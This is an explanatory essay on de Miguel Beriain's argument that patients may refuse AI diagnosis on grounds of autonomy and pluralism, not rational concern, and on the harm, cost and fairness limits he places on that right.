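# Íñigo de Miguel Beriain on a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning

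## What right to refuse AI did Ploug and Holm propose?

In medical ethics, the right to refuse AI is a patient's claim to receive care without the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnosis and treatment planning. For example, a woman with a persistent cough might agree to a chest scan but ask that no AI system read the images. She wants a radiologist to read them, explain what they show and advise her on what to do next. Hospitals know how to deal with a patient who refuses a scan, but their obligations to one who accepts the scan and objects to the software are much less settled.

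In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Thomas Ploug is a professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University in Denmark. Søren Holm, a doctor by training, works on medical ethics in Manchester and Oslo. Íñigo de Miguel Beriain, who works on law and bioethics at the University of the Basque Country, answered them in the same journal that year. Romeo, Guillén and colleagues, in *Inteligencia artificial en salud*, list him as a distinguished researcher in the university's group on law and the human genome.

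In *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020), de Miguel Beriain agrees that the right should exist, but bases it on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead of rational worries about AI. He would allow exceptions where honouring it would mean harmful or futile treatment, cost too much, or leave other patients without adequate care.

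### What consent leaves open

Patients can already refuse medical interventions. Under the doctrine of informed consent, a clinician may proceed only once a competent patient has authorised the intervention freely and with an adequate understanding of it. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, his doctoral thesis on AI and clinical relationships, follows the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in adding that the clinician must disclose whatever is "material", meaning sufficiently relevant to the patient's decision. These rules let the woman with the cough decline the scan, but do not clearly let her decide who or what reads it. According to Hatherley, American courts usually count the diagnosis, the treatment and their risks as material, but not how the doctor reached them. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which deals with Britain's National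 Health Service, describes a similar gap. A patient there may refuse treatment because she distrusts AI, or for any other reason, but it is less clear that she may stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of her tissue.

The gap matters because most medical AI works in the background as decision support. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, uses the term for systems that give clinicians information or recommendations and leave the judgement to them. One such system might estimate an intensive-care patient's chance of dying within thirty days. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...*, describes a scale of automation. (The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law, and its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.) At the low end, software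 labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant, and a doctor looks at both the photograph and the label. A more automated system sorts the images and shows a doctor only the borderline ones. At the high end, the system decides alone, as an insulin pump might if it learned a patient's habits and set the dose accordingly.

Another problem is opacity. Sometimes a model is opaque only because a company keeps its workings secret or because the user has no training in computing. Hatherley, drawing on a distinction from Jenna Burrell, is worried about the kind that remains even with full access and expertise. A neural network turns a scan into a prediction by combining a very large number of numerical weights, adjusted in training until its errors are small. An individual weight may not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as the ragged edge of a nodule, so there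 may be no way to restate the calculation as medical reasons. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, contrast this with how a doctor reasons. A doctor looks for the hypothesis that best explains the signs and symptoms and can explain the steps when a patient asks, and even "I have seen many patients like you" is a reason of sorts.

### Three grounds for two versions of the right

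Ploug and Holm distinguish a weak and a strong version of the right. The weak version lets a patient refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by an AI system. The strong version lets her refuse any involvement of AI in either. A radiologist who consulted an AI system's output while reading the chest scan, and checked that output critically, would satisfy the weak version, so the woman with the cough would need the strong version to get what she asked for.

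Their first argument is that a good medical decision depends on the patient's values, which AI systems are poor at finding out. Medical records seldom contain anything about them. Social media might, but privacy settings hide much of it, people manage the impression they give online, and preferences change. A doctor can ask, and by asking can help a patient work out what she wants. Without that conversation, the recommended treatment may not suit the patient. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an example Hatherley borrows from the ethicist Rosalind McDougall, ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to prolong life, which is the wrong ranking for someone who would give up some months of life for comfort. Holm (2024), in *AI in medicine*, makes the more general point that AI advice mostly rests on an implicit "fixed hierarchy of interests", whereas patients' interests differ.

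The conclusion is that patients may refuse to leave the decision to AI systems as long as those systems cannot hold a meaningful, open-ended dialogue with them about their values. According to Hatherley, this supports only the weak version of the right. If a doctor talks with the patient and weighs the system's advice in light of what she says, the objection has been answered, even though AI took part.

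The condition in that inference has also become harder to assess since 2020. Ploug and Holm wrote before large language models, which can converse at length about almost anything, reached the clinic. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, discuss patients who ask their doctors not to consult such a model. We can no longer assume that there will be no conversation with the AI, though whether one would count as meaningful in Ploug and Holm's sense is open to argument.

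The argument from bias and opacity starts from the premise that AI systems can treat some groups of patients worse than others without good reason, and that their opacity makes this hard to spot. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, trace the bias to skewed training data and to the people who labelled those data. They cite research finding that correcting the racial bias of a prediction algorithm widely used in health care would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

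Ploug and Holm consider the objection that doctors are biased too. They answer that many safeguards already keep human bias in check: doctors decide in teams, study medical ethics and law, must obtain consent, and can lose their reputations. If patients have good reason to think the checks on AI are weaker, they should be free to choose whether to take the risk. Hatherley again reports that this argument supports only the weak version of the right, under which a patient can demand that a physician scrutinise the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

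Scrutiny may not be able to do that much. A radiologist who checks an opaque system sees its result but not its reasoning, and cannot detect from one chest scan a bias that emerges only in the statistics of thousands of patients. Ploug and Holm's own article on second opinions collects evidence of automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to rely too heavily on a system's advice or to substitute it for their own judgement. So either the weak version protects patients from bias less well than it seems to, or the argument from bias supports a stronger conclusion than Ploug and Holm drew from it.

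That leaves society. Here the premise is that people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, and that the spread of AI through health care gives them some. Patients may fear that medicine will become less humane, that doctors will lose their skills, that a few systems will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI will end up in control of important institutions. From this Ploug and Holm infer that a patient may decline to take part. Hatherley counts five reasons they give for honouring such a refusal:

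- A democratic society should be responsive to the rational concerns of groups of citizens and let them act on those concerns.
- Acting on one's concerns is an exercise of autonomy, which liberal societies exist partly to promote.
- Health care already makes room for minority convictions out of solidarity, as it does for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions.
- Refusals might reduce the harm that people fear.
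- Rational concerns respond to evidence, which gives society an ethical and an intellectual reason to let people act on them.

Only this argument supports the strong version. The concern is about what happens to the health system as AI spreads through it, and not primarily about what Ploug and Holm call "AI involvement in 'my' particular treatment". A radiologist who double-checks every output does not relieve this concern, because the hospital has still bought the system, fed it another scan and become a little more dependent on it.

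It is harder to say how much AI the strong version would exclude. A modern scanner may use machine learning to form the image before any person or program reads it. In their 2023 article, Ploug and Holm describe a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis, "not from the involvement of AI equipment altogether", and to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and the plan. According to Hatherley's 2024 article, they also concede that where AI is part of basic equipment, the right could shrink to a right to demand that clinicians use less of it. On this reading, the woman with the cough can insist on a human reader, though perhaps not on a scanner without machine learning.

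### What makes a concern rational

Ploug and Holm give a patient the strong right only if her fear about AI passes a test, which Hatherley quotes in his 2024 article. She must be able to give a consistent explanation of how society may end up in an undesirable state, and the explanation must fit both the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of a group of informed people. She does not have to show that the bad outcome is likely. In his thesis, Hatherley refers to concerns that are "minimally plausible", which is a much lower standard than likelihood.

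The test rests on the idea of public reason, for which Ploug and Holm cite John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* and Jürgen Habermas's *The Inclusion of the Other*. Rawls starts from the fact that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and about what makes a life worthwhile. He thinks that when they make laws for one another, they owe each other reasons that the others could accept without first converting. A politician who wants shops to close on Sundays can argue that shop workers need a common day of rest. A sincere belief that God commands it would not count as a public reason. Habermas puts more weight on actual discussion among the people a rule affects, but he also looks for reasons that people with different convictions can accept.

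Public reason may seem out of place in a radiology department, since Rawls designed it for constitutions and fundamental questions of justice, and a patient who declines an operation does not ordinarily have to justify herself to her fellow citizens. Ploug and Holm's 2023 article helps explain why they use it. They write that the right to diagnosis by physicians alone "is best justified as a protection of the citizen as a political actor", provided that the patient's concerns about AI meet the conditions of rationality and public reason. They now treat protection from a bad diagnosis as a side benefit, and think a second opinion, possibly from another AI system, serves that purpose better. On this view, refusing AI is closer to boycotting a product than to declining a drug. A boycott is an attempt to influence how everyone will live, so it at least makes sense to ask for reasons that everyone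 can assess.

Two invented patients show how the test works. Both need a chest scan and both ask that only a radiologist read it.

Elena is afraid that a single company will come to control diagnosis. Hospitals buy the system that performs best, and every scan it reads supplies data for improving it, so rivals fall behind. Meanwhile radiologists read fewer scans unaided and get worse at it, until no hospital can do without the system, whatever the company charges. Her account is coherent, and there is some evidence for parts of it. Ploug and Holm cite a study in which primary care doctors reported losing clinical knowledge, and confidence in their own decisions, after electronic records came in. The study didn't examine diagnostic AI or monopoly, but Elena needs only a plausible account. At least some informed people share her concern, since Ploug and Holm list the monopolisation of diagnosis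 among their own examples, so she passes the test. She would pass even if she accepted that the system reads chest scans better than her radiologist does, because her concern isn't about the accuracy of her own result. If hospitals turned out to change suppliers every few years without trouble, her concern would lose much of its force, and a rational person in her position would be expected to notice.

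Samuel believes that God gave the task of judging a sick body to human beings and that handing it to a machine is wrong. His view may be as consistent as Elena's, and he may hold it more firmly. But it fails the test, because it makes no prediction about society that scientific evidence could support or refute, and informed people who do not share his faith have no reason to accept it. He could argue instead that people will come to treat one another with less care where machines judge the sick. That argument is close to one of the concerns on Ploug and Holm's list and might well pass. But it would not be his reason for refusing, and he may be too honest to offer it.

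The comparison with Jehovah's Witnesses does not obviously help Samuel. As Hatherley reports it, the argument is that a system which already accommodates unusual convictions should accommodate rational concerns as well, not that religious convictions are rational concerns. Under the weak version, Samuel still gets a doctor who talks with him and checks the machine's work. Elena gets a radiologist who works without the machine, which is what Samuel asked for. De Miguel Beriain objects that a hospital could justify this difference only by passing judgement on Samuel's religion.

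## Why does de Miguel Beriain base the right on pluralism and autonomy?

De Miguel Beriain thinks that what he calls Ploug and Holm's "rational interest defence" of the right fails unless we are willing to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He makes this point in one sentence of his abstract, and the steps below are a reconstruction of the reasoning behind it.

If only a rational concern entitled a patient to refuse AI, whoever takes the request, perhaps a busy radiographer, would have to judge whether the concern is rational. Many of the patients who object will have religious or ideological reasons, so the radiographer would have to decide which convictions are reasonable. But a public hospital serves people of every faith and political persuasion, and it should not judge their convictions. So if patients do have a right to refuse AI, it needs a different basis.

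Samuel objects to the machine on religious grounds. Under Ploug and Holm's test, the radiographer would have to judge whether informed people could reasonably hold his belief and, when it failed, send him to the machine anyway. Political convictions would be harder to judge, since they usually mix values with predictions. A patient who thinks that large companies corrupt every public service they touch is making a prediction, and Elena's fear of a monopoly in diagnosis is a milder one. A hospital employee would have to decide where, between those two views, an opinion stops passing the test.

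Ploug and Holm could reply that the reasons that justify a right need not be conditions for using it. Voting rights rest partly on the idea that citizens can form a considered view of public affairs, but voters don't have to show that they have one. A hospital could likewise let every patient refuse AI because some have rational concerns and questioning them all would be intrusive. Samuel would then get his human reader without having to give reasons. But this reading does not fit well with Ploug and Holm's 2023 article, in which they still make rationality and public reason conditions of the right. Even if they adopted it, Samuel's right would depend on other people's reasons for wanting one.

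Part of Ploug and Holm's own case also counts against the restriction. Two of the five reasons Hatherley finds in it are that acting on one's concerns is an exercise of autonomy and that health care already accommodates Jehovah's Witnesses. Neither requires the concern to be rational. Samuel exercises his autonomy as much as Elena does when he acts on his beliefs, and hospitals do not ask Jehovah's Witnesses to show that their reading of scripture fits the evidence. Ploug and Holm can answer that evidence could change Elena's mind and that a democracy should respond to concerns of that kind. That is a good reason to give Elena's view more weight in a debate about health policy, but a weaker reason to deny Samuel a radiologist.

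### What each value contributes

De Miguel Beriain instead bases the right on values such as social pluralism or individual autonomy. Social pluralism is the coexistence of different religions, ideologies and ways of life, which public institutions should respect. Autonomy is a person's authority to decide about her own life and body according to her own values.

De Miguel Beriain joins pluralism and autonomy with an "or", but his argument seems to need both. Pluralism explains why a hospital should not rank Samuel's reasons below Elena's. It does not show that either of them should get a human reader, because a hospital that refused both requests would be treating their convictions equally. He has to rely on autonomy for the claim to a human reader.

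In slides for a 2024 talk in Basel, Holm explains the value of autonomy in a way that would fit de Miguel Beriain's argument. Whether or not a person has good reasons for her choices, they let her pursue a plan of life and partly make her who she is, and overriding them shows a lack of respect for her as a competent chooser.

English law takes a similar view of medical decisions. *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, discusses Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disorder who had spent more than a year in intensive care. The court decided that patients may disbelieve their doctors and still have capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision. Others may decide for an adult if a disorder seriously impairs her ability to decide, but a mistaken belief is not enough. On de Miguel Beriain's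 grounds, a hospital could check Samuel's capacity in the same way and would not need to discuss God with him.

His abstract does not mention informed consent or explainability. The grounds he gives, pluralism and autonomy, would hold even if AI systems could explain every result, since Samuel would still object to them.

### Refusing blood and refusing software

The obvious precedent is Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood, and de Miguel Beriain's reference list includes an article on it by Carlo Petrini. A later Spanish case, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), shows how far the comparison holds. After doctors advised surgery in 2017, Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, registered an advance directive and a lasting power of attorney. Both recorded that she refused blood in any situation, even if her life was in danger, but would accept any treatment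 that did not involve it. The following year, doctors gave her blood during emergency surgery.

According to the Council of Europe's *ECHR Grand Chamber ruling against Spain*, the judges unanimously found a violation of her right to private life, read in the light of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They based this finding on the decision-making process, which lacked essential information about her documented wishes, and not on whether her belief about blood was reasonable. They ordered Spain to pay her 26,000 euros in damages and costs.

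Like her, Samuel wants the care on offer with one element left out, for a religious reason that most of his fellow citizens do not share. If a hospital should respect such a reason from a patient who refuses blood and may die, it is hard to see why it should demand a better one from a patient who refuses AI software.

Even a refusal of blood does not always prevail. Cranmer (2024), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and the right to refuse medical treatment*, reports that in November 2024 the same court found no violation in a Danish case in which doctors had given an emergency transfusion despite an advance refusal.

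The comparison fails because a transfusion puts something into a person's body, and doing that against her will can be a crime. *Physician autonomy and patient rights* describes an Italian court that convicted a doctor of criminal assault for transfusing a patient who had refused, and rejected the defence that the transfusion was urgently necessary. A radiologist who ran Samuel's scan through a program against his wishes might wrong him, but she would not touch him. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that in Britain's National Health Service, patients have strong rights over their bodies, while professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run. An AI reading of a scan looks much more like processing a sample than giving a transfusion.

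A second difference is that Samuel needs somebody to do the work that the software would have done, whereas a patient who refuses blood asks doctors to leave something out. This difference is smaller than it seems, because respecting a refusal of blood also takes work. Pindo Mulla wanted an operation, and operating without blood takes preparation. Many hospitals now practise patient blood management, a set of techniques for reducing the need for transfusions.

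### Does autonomy support the strong version?

Ploug and Holm relied on rational concern alone to support the strong version of the right, under which a patient may refuse any involvement of AI. If de Miguel Beriain drops that argument, he has to show that autonomy and pluralism can support the strong version without it. Otherwise he is left with the weak version, under which a doctor checks the AI's work for Samuel. Ploug and Holm have not raised this problem in reply to him; it comes from comparing the two positions.

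They thought autonomy supported only the weak version, but their argument was about treatment that ignores the patient's values, which a conversation with a doctor can prevent. Samuel's complaint is different because one of his values concerns who judges his body, and no conversation about treatment options will satisfy it as long as the machine takes part. Their conclusion therefore doesn't refute de Miguel Beriain, but he still has to explain why autonomy should extend to how a doctor reaches a diagnosis.

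The usual accounts of autonomy do not support a right that strong. Hatherley, following Beauchamp and Childress, describes a negative duty not to interfere with patients' choices and a positive duty to support those choices by disclosing information and engaging with patients' values. Neither duty obviously includes supplying a different reader for a scan. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* similarly argues that autonomy is a strong reason to let patients refuse treatment, but that most people do not think it gives patients a right to demand treatment.

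Temsah and colleagues, writing about large language models in October 2026, apply this reasoning directly to AI, though they cite neither de Miguel Beriain nor Ploug and Holm. They accept that patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies, over their health information and over decisions that directly affect their care. They think claims over the tools a clinician thinks with are less clearly established, and that autonomy alone does not entitle a patient to dictate those tools. Hatherley reports a comparison by the legal scholar Glenn Cohen that supports their view. A doctor also draws on vague memories of lectures, on journal articles and on her last thirty patients, and she does not have to disclose all of these, let alone stop using them when a patient asks.

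The comparison fits a textbook better than a program that reads scans. The doctor has to apply a textbook's general information to Samuel. The program analyzes his scan and reports a finding about him, which is closer to what a colleague does when the radiologist asks for a second opinion.

Temsah and colleagues also distinguish a negative claim to be free of unwanted AI from a positive claim to the staff, time and equipment needed for an alternative. They think the negative claim can be strong, particularly when privacy or an important automated decision is at stake, and that the positive claim is harder to justify. Which claim Samuel is making depends on how the hospital works. If a radiologist reads every scan and the software only adds a second look, he is making the negative claim, because he is asking her to switch the software off. He is making the positive claim if the software clears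 most scans and she sees only the doubtful ones, because reading his scan would take time she would have spent on someone else.

De Miguel Beriain could accept that distinction, but his position conflicts with their view that the strength of an objection depends on the interest behind it. Their examples include insecure health data, weak human oversight, past discrimination and models that may not have been validated on people like the patient, but not religious conviction or Elena's fear of monopoly. In practice they are more generous, advising clinicians to respect a competent patient's wish to avoid AI wherever this is safe and feasible, and to ask about the concerns behind it. A clinician may well need to ask to find an arrangement that works. But if the answer also decides how much the refusal counts, the hospital is again judging the patient's reasons.

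### From refusal to second opinions

Ploug and Holm's 2023 article on second opinions, which appeared online in 2022, does not cite de Miguel Beriain. In it, Ploug and Holm keep refusal as a political right but give three reasons for thinking that it protects patients poorly from inaccurate or biased AI. A patient who refuses can avoid the consequences of a faulty diagnosis but cannot correct the fault. She also loses any benefit the system would have brought her. As AI improves, that loss will grow, so people may stop using the right. Ploug and Holm cite research on informed consent suggesting that people consent out of habit partly because they want what consent gets them.

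Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion, an independent assessment that the health service has a duty to provide. One of their arguments is that an AI system with fixed settings gives the same output whenever it receives the same data, so asking it to look again is pointless, whereas a doctor who looks again may notice what she missed. The patient therefore needs another assessor, which could be a second AI system if it is substantially independent of the first. Ploug and Holm expect competition to make AI second opinions affordable, while independent physicians may become harder to find as doctors lose practice. For now they favour offering a choice between an AI and a physician, but they allow that evidence may eventually justify offering only the AI opinion.

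This is a reasonable answer to a patient who fears a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help Samuel, who would have two machines assessing his body instead of one, and it makes Elena's hospital more dependent on AI. The three reasons are also much weaker when the objection isn't about accuracy. Pindo Mulla's refusal would have denied her the benefit of a transfusion, but nobody would say that this made her right to refuse ineffective, because the right protected something other than her health.

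Neither Holm nor Ploug has since given up on refusal. Holm's 2024 slides still list a right to refuse AI and receive human-only care, along with a right to a second opinion. In a commentary summarised in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and his co-authors call for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion. Ploug says this is because patients differ in how they value accuracy, freedom from bias and the involvement of AI. His reasoning is much closer to de Miguel Beriain's pluralism than to a test of public reason.

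### The best answer open to de Miguel Beriain

His best answer is probably to give up any claim over how doctors think and to argue instead about who takes part in a patient's care. Temsah and colleagues themselves compare AI assistance to trainees taking part in surgery, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing who is involved. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* adds that patients can have a valid interest in seeing a doctor of their own gender or attending a religiously affiliated hospital, if they have the option. A hospital that grants such a request does not ask the patient to defend it by public reason. If an AI system that reads scans is more like a participant than a textbook, Samuel's request belongs in the same group.

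The same article also contains the main objection to this answer. It quotes the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who thinks the right to autonomy should be stronger the more private a choice is and "the less it directly affects others". Samuel's choice is private because it concerns his own scan and his own idea of how to live, but it affects others once it takes up a radiologist's time.

De Miguel Beriain could reply that reading a scan without AI is an ordinary service, since plenty of radiologists can still read a chest scan unaided. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* allows an exception to the rule that patients cannot demand treatment: where other physicians would provide what a patient asks for, a doctor who refuses does seem to compromise the patient's autonomy. Pluralism then strengthens the claim, because a hospital that arranges a human reader for Elena has shown that it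 can do so, and would need a reason to turn Samuel away that did not rest on a low opinion of his religion.

This supports the strong version only while human readers are available, which may not be for long. In a 2025 pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, many respondents would let patients reject AI even if the decision was unwise, but some asked what use the right would be once doctors had lost the skill to read scans themselves. Van Kolfschooten finds the same weakness in the legal right to physical integrity, which lets patients refuse an automated medical decision but doesn't guarantee them a human one. To ensure that someone could still read Samuel's scan after he refused the software, de Miguel Beriain would have to argue that a public health service has a duty to a plural society to keep some radiologists in practice.

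## When does he think the right should give way?

De Miguel Beriain would let a hospital refuse a request for human-only care in at least three cases: if honouring it would conflict with a physician's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, if it would cost too much, or if it would deprive other patients of their right to adequate care. He gives no threshold for any of these limits in the abstract.

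### Unnecessary harm and futile treatment

A patient who refuses AI could make her doctor harm her. If she refuses a drug, the doctor doesn't give it, but if she refuses AI, she still expects treatment. Without the information AI would have supplied, the doctor may have to choose a more drastic one.

De Miguel Beriain had already described a case like this in *Medicina personalizada, algoritmos predictivos y utilización de sistemas de decisión automatizados* (2019), an article on the ethics of medical AI. Breast screening sometimes finds "high-risk lesions", which are not clearly benign or malignant. About 15 per cent become cancers. Surgeons often remove them to be safe, but many of these operations prove unnecessary. Researchers in Massachusetts built a model that sorts the lesions using information such as family history, earlier biopsies and age at menopause. In a test on 335 lesions,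 it identified 97 per cent of the cancers and reduced unnecessary operations by at least 30 per cent. De Miguel Beriain points out that a patient who knows what the model is for could withhold her data, leaving the hospital to offer a treatment that is more expensive and, for most patients, worse. She might do this because she suspects the hospital wants a reason to deny her the operation.

She might also have a good reason to refuse. Suppose that, without the model, surgeons would remove all of 1,000 such lesions. At the rates he gives, 850 women would have an operation they didn't need. The model would spare about 255 of them but miss four or five of the 150 cancers. De Miguel Beriain accepts that using the model exposes some patients to a mortal risk that current practice removes. So whether the operation counts as unnecessary harm depends partly on how a woman weighs surgery against a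 small chance of a missed cancer, and under the principle of autonomy that judgement would normally be hers. In 2019 he left the conflict open, writing that patients have a duty to give the health system reliable information about their health but can also expect nobody to use their data for purposes they have not agreed to.

On futile treatment, his reference list includes Luce's *Physicians do not have a responsibility to provide futile or unreasonable care* (1995). One of the several definitions of futility Luce mentions is treatment that does not benefit the patient as a whole. By that definition, a drug that shrinks a tumour could still be futile if it neither prolongs the patient's life nor makes them more comfortable. Luce distinguishes futile care from unreasonable care, which is excessive and lacks general agreement. Luce argues that physicians may decline to give either, even when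 a patient or family insists, because physicians have duties to do good, avoid harm and distribute resources fairly.

Luce writes about patients who demand treatment, which bears only indirectly on patients who refuse AI. A man with advanced lung cancer might want another course of chemotherapy but refuse a program that predicts whether it would help him. If his oncologist can already tell that it won't, she may decline to give it, whether or not he accepts the program. If the program alone could tell, respecting his refusal means she knows only how often the treatment fails in patients like him, so she can't be sure it is futile. Futility therefore restricts the right to refuse AI less than it first seems to, and this limit depends mostly on the possibility of harm.

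Saying that the right gives way could mean that the hospital may run the software against the patient's wishes, or that it may offer her only AI-assisted care and let her decline it. The second reading fits much better with an argument from autonomy, but it means that some patients will leave without care.

In *Cost-equivalence and Pluralism in Publicly-funded Health-care Systems*, which de Miguel Beriain also cites, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2017) argue for offering second-best treatments partly because a patient who cannot get the substitute she wants may make an even worse choice and forgo treatment. They add that a doctor can advise against an option and still provide it without endorsing it, and that withholding it purely for the patient's own good is hard to distinguish from paternalism. On their view, the risk to Samuel himself would be a weak reason to deny him a human reader.

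They do require the substitute to be reasonable. Under their pragmatic test, there must be reliable evidence about its effects and cost, that evidence must suggest it is better than no treatment, and at least some qualified practitioners must be willing to provide it. A radiologist's unaided reading of a chest scan would easily pass this test today.

### How better AI tightens the harm limit

When de Miguel Beriain wrote, a patient who refused AI often gave up little, because the systems were new and doctors could do most of what the systems did. That has changed. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both asked questions and ordered tests before reaching a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was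 right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

If "unnecessary harm" means any harm that AI would probably have prevented, these results suggest that the right would not protect a great many refusals. Out of 100 patients with very hard cases, 47 more would get the right diagnosis from the system than from the generalists. As AI improves, the right would shrink until it covered only cases in which patients lose almost nothing by refusing. A hospital could narrow the gap by sending patients who refuse AI to specialists, whom the study did not test, but this would cost more and take up the time of scarcer doctors.

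De Miguel Beriain could avoid this result by measuring harm against a fixed floor instead of against the best available care. Wilkinson and Savulescu's test of reasonableness is roughly such a floor. Better AI doesn't make an unaided diagnosis worse than no diagnosis. The hospital would have to tell patients how much accuracy they would give up by refusing AI, and the patients could then decide. Even this floor may not protect the right for ever, because the test also requires practitioners willing to provide the treatment. A doctor who has seen the Microsoft figures may come to think that diagnosing a difficult case without AI is negligent.

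### When refusals cost too much

Wilkinson and Savulescu start from the idea that patients should be free to choose their treatment as long as they do not harm others. In a health service with a fixed budget, patients can harm others by using up money. Under their cost-equivalence principle, a publicly funded service should therefore offer the most effective treatment available and reasonable alternatives that cost the same or less. In one of their examples, Julia wants to quit smoking and prefers cytisine, a naturally derived drug, to the recommended varenicline. The evidence for cytisine was less certain, but a course cost £16.79, compared with £163.80 for varenicline, so providing it would not cost the service more.

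De Miguel Beriain asks whether the treatment is reasonable, not whether the patient's request is, partly because people disagree about whether a religious doctrine makes a request reasonable. This would let a hospital limit the right without judging anyone's ideology or religion.

In an invented example of how the principle would apply to Samuel, a hospital has 1,000 chest scans to read. An AI-assisted reading takes a radiologist 5 minutes and costs €20, including her pay. A human-only reading takes 20 minutes and costs €60. If nobody refuses AI, the work takes about 83 hours and costs €20,000. Each refusal adds 15 minutes and €40.

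| Patients who refuse | Extra cost | Extra radiologist time | AI-assisted readings that would fit in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €800 | 5 hours | 60 |
| 300 | €12,000 | 75 hours | 900 |

Twenty refusals raise the bill by 4 per cent, which a hospital could probably absorb. Three hundred raise it by 60 per cent, and the cost limit becomes a serious consideration. De Miguel Beriain does not say in his abstract where between these figures the cost becomes too high. He also does not say whether to count it across the whole service or per patient, although the cost per patient is €40 in both cases.

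Strict cost-equivalence would rule out even a single refusal, because it would cost €60 instead of €20. Wilkinson and Savulescu suggest two ways to reduce the cost of an expensive alternative. One is to provide less of it, such as a shorter course of massage for back pain, but a radiologist can't usefully read a third of a scan. The other is to let the patient pay the difference. They argue that this would not make the rich healthier than the poor, because the patient is paying for a less effective treatment. That is a fair answer about health, but Samuel wants a human reader for religious reasons, and with a €40 charge, only believers with money to spare could act on their beliefs.

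Another version of the principle supports his position better. Health services often bear the extra costs when a patient refuses treatment, for example when a Jehovah's Witness who declines a transfusion needs a longer stay in hospital. Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that a service that does this should also provide a substitute that costs no more than the refusal would. Suppose that one unread scan in a hundred hides a tumour, and that finding it late adds €10,000 to the cost of treatment. An unread scan then costs the service €100 on average, so paying €60 for a human reading saves money. But the argument works only for patients who would otherwise go without a reading. Samuel might, but if Elena would accept the AI reading, the hospital saves nothing by accommodating her.

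### When other patients lose out

Wilkinson and Savulescu worry about cost mainly because it can reduce other patients' access to care, though they note that the government can prevent this by raising the health budget. De Miguel Beriain lists cost and the rights of other patients separately, which makes sense because a hospital can run short of radiologists while it still has money.

Suppose the hospital has the €12,000 it needs for 300 refusals but can't hire anyone to do the work. Its existing radiologists must then spend 75 hours on them, and up to 900 AI-assisted readings have to wait. The limit concerning other patients therefore applies, even though the hospital can afford the refusals. If it can find the radiologists but not the money, only the cost limit applies, at least until the hospital starts cutting other services to pay them. Neither limit would normally apply to twenty refusals,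 but in a department with no spare time, even the 5 hours they take could delay another patient's diagnosis. The harm limit concerns the chance that a human reader will miss something on Samuel's own scan, which is the same however many patients refuse.

The patients who wait may also have a strong claim. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI where evidence shows that it improves the health of the population. If so, Samuel's refusal could delay other patients' access to medical AI, and they could appeal to that right.

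Scarcity also brings back the problem that led de Miguel Beriain to reject the test of rational concern. If the hospital can honour only 100 of the 300 refusals, it would be tempting to rank them by how good the patients' reasons are. Elena would then get her radiologist and Samuel would not. The hospital could avoid this with a lottery, or with a separate queue that gives the patients who refuse AI only the radiologist time they would have used anyway. For 300 patients that is 25 hours, enough for 75 human-only readings, and the other 225 patients would have to wait. Patients outside the queue would lose nothing, but waiting is dangerous for a patient whose scan shows an early tumour. The queue could therefore protect other patients only by making the harm limit more pressing for those in it.

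### Do the limits answer Hatherley's objections?

Hatherley rejects the strong version of the right for two reasons. Both are objections to Ploug and Holm, but they can also be used to test de Miguel Beriain's position.

One of Hatherley's arguments concerns managed care, in which an insurer holds down costs by controlling which doctors and treatments its members can use. People have long had rational concerns about what managed care does to medicine, and Hatherley points out that some of these concerns overlap with those about AI. If a rational concern about a practice were enough to give patients a right to refuse it, they would have a right to refuse managed care. Hatherley thinks the claim that they have such a right is false or, at best, "purely aspirational".

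This argument does not apply to de Miguel Beriain as it stands, because he does not base the right on rational concern. But basing it on autonomy and pluralism could make the problem worse. Ploug and Holm's test at least requires a patient who objects to managed care to have an account that fits the evidence, while de Miguel Beriain would not require one. He therefore depends on his limits to keep the right from covering everything a patient might dislike about a health system. Those limits would probably rule out a right to refuse managed care, since a member who avoided the insurer's controls but kept the insurance would raise costs for everyone else in the plan.

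In practice, he and Hatherley would both turn this patient down. Hatherley thinks she has no claim for the insurer to answer, whereas de Miguel Beriain thinks she does, so the insurer or hospital must show that a limit applies. A hospital facing 20 refusals and a bill for €800 might not be able to show that.

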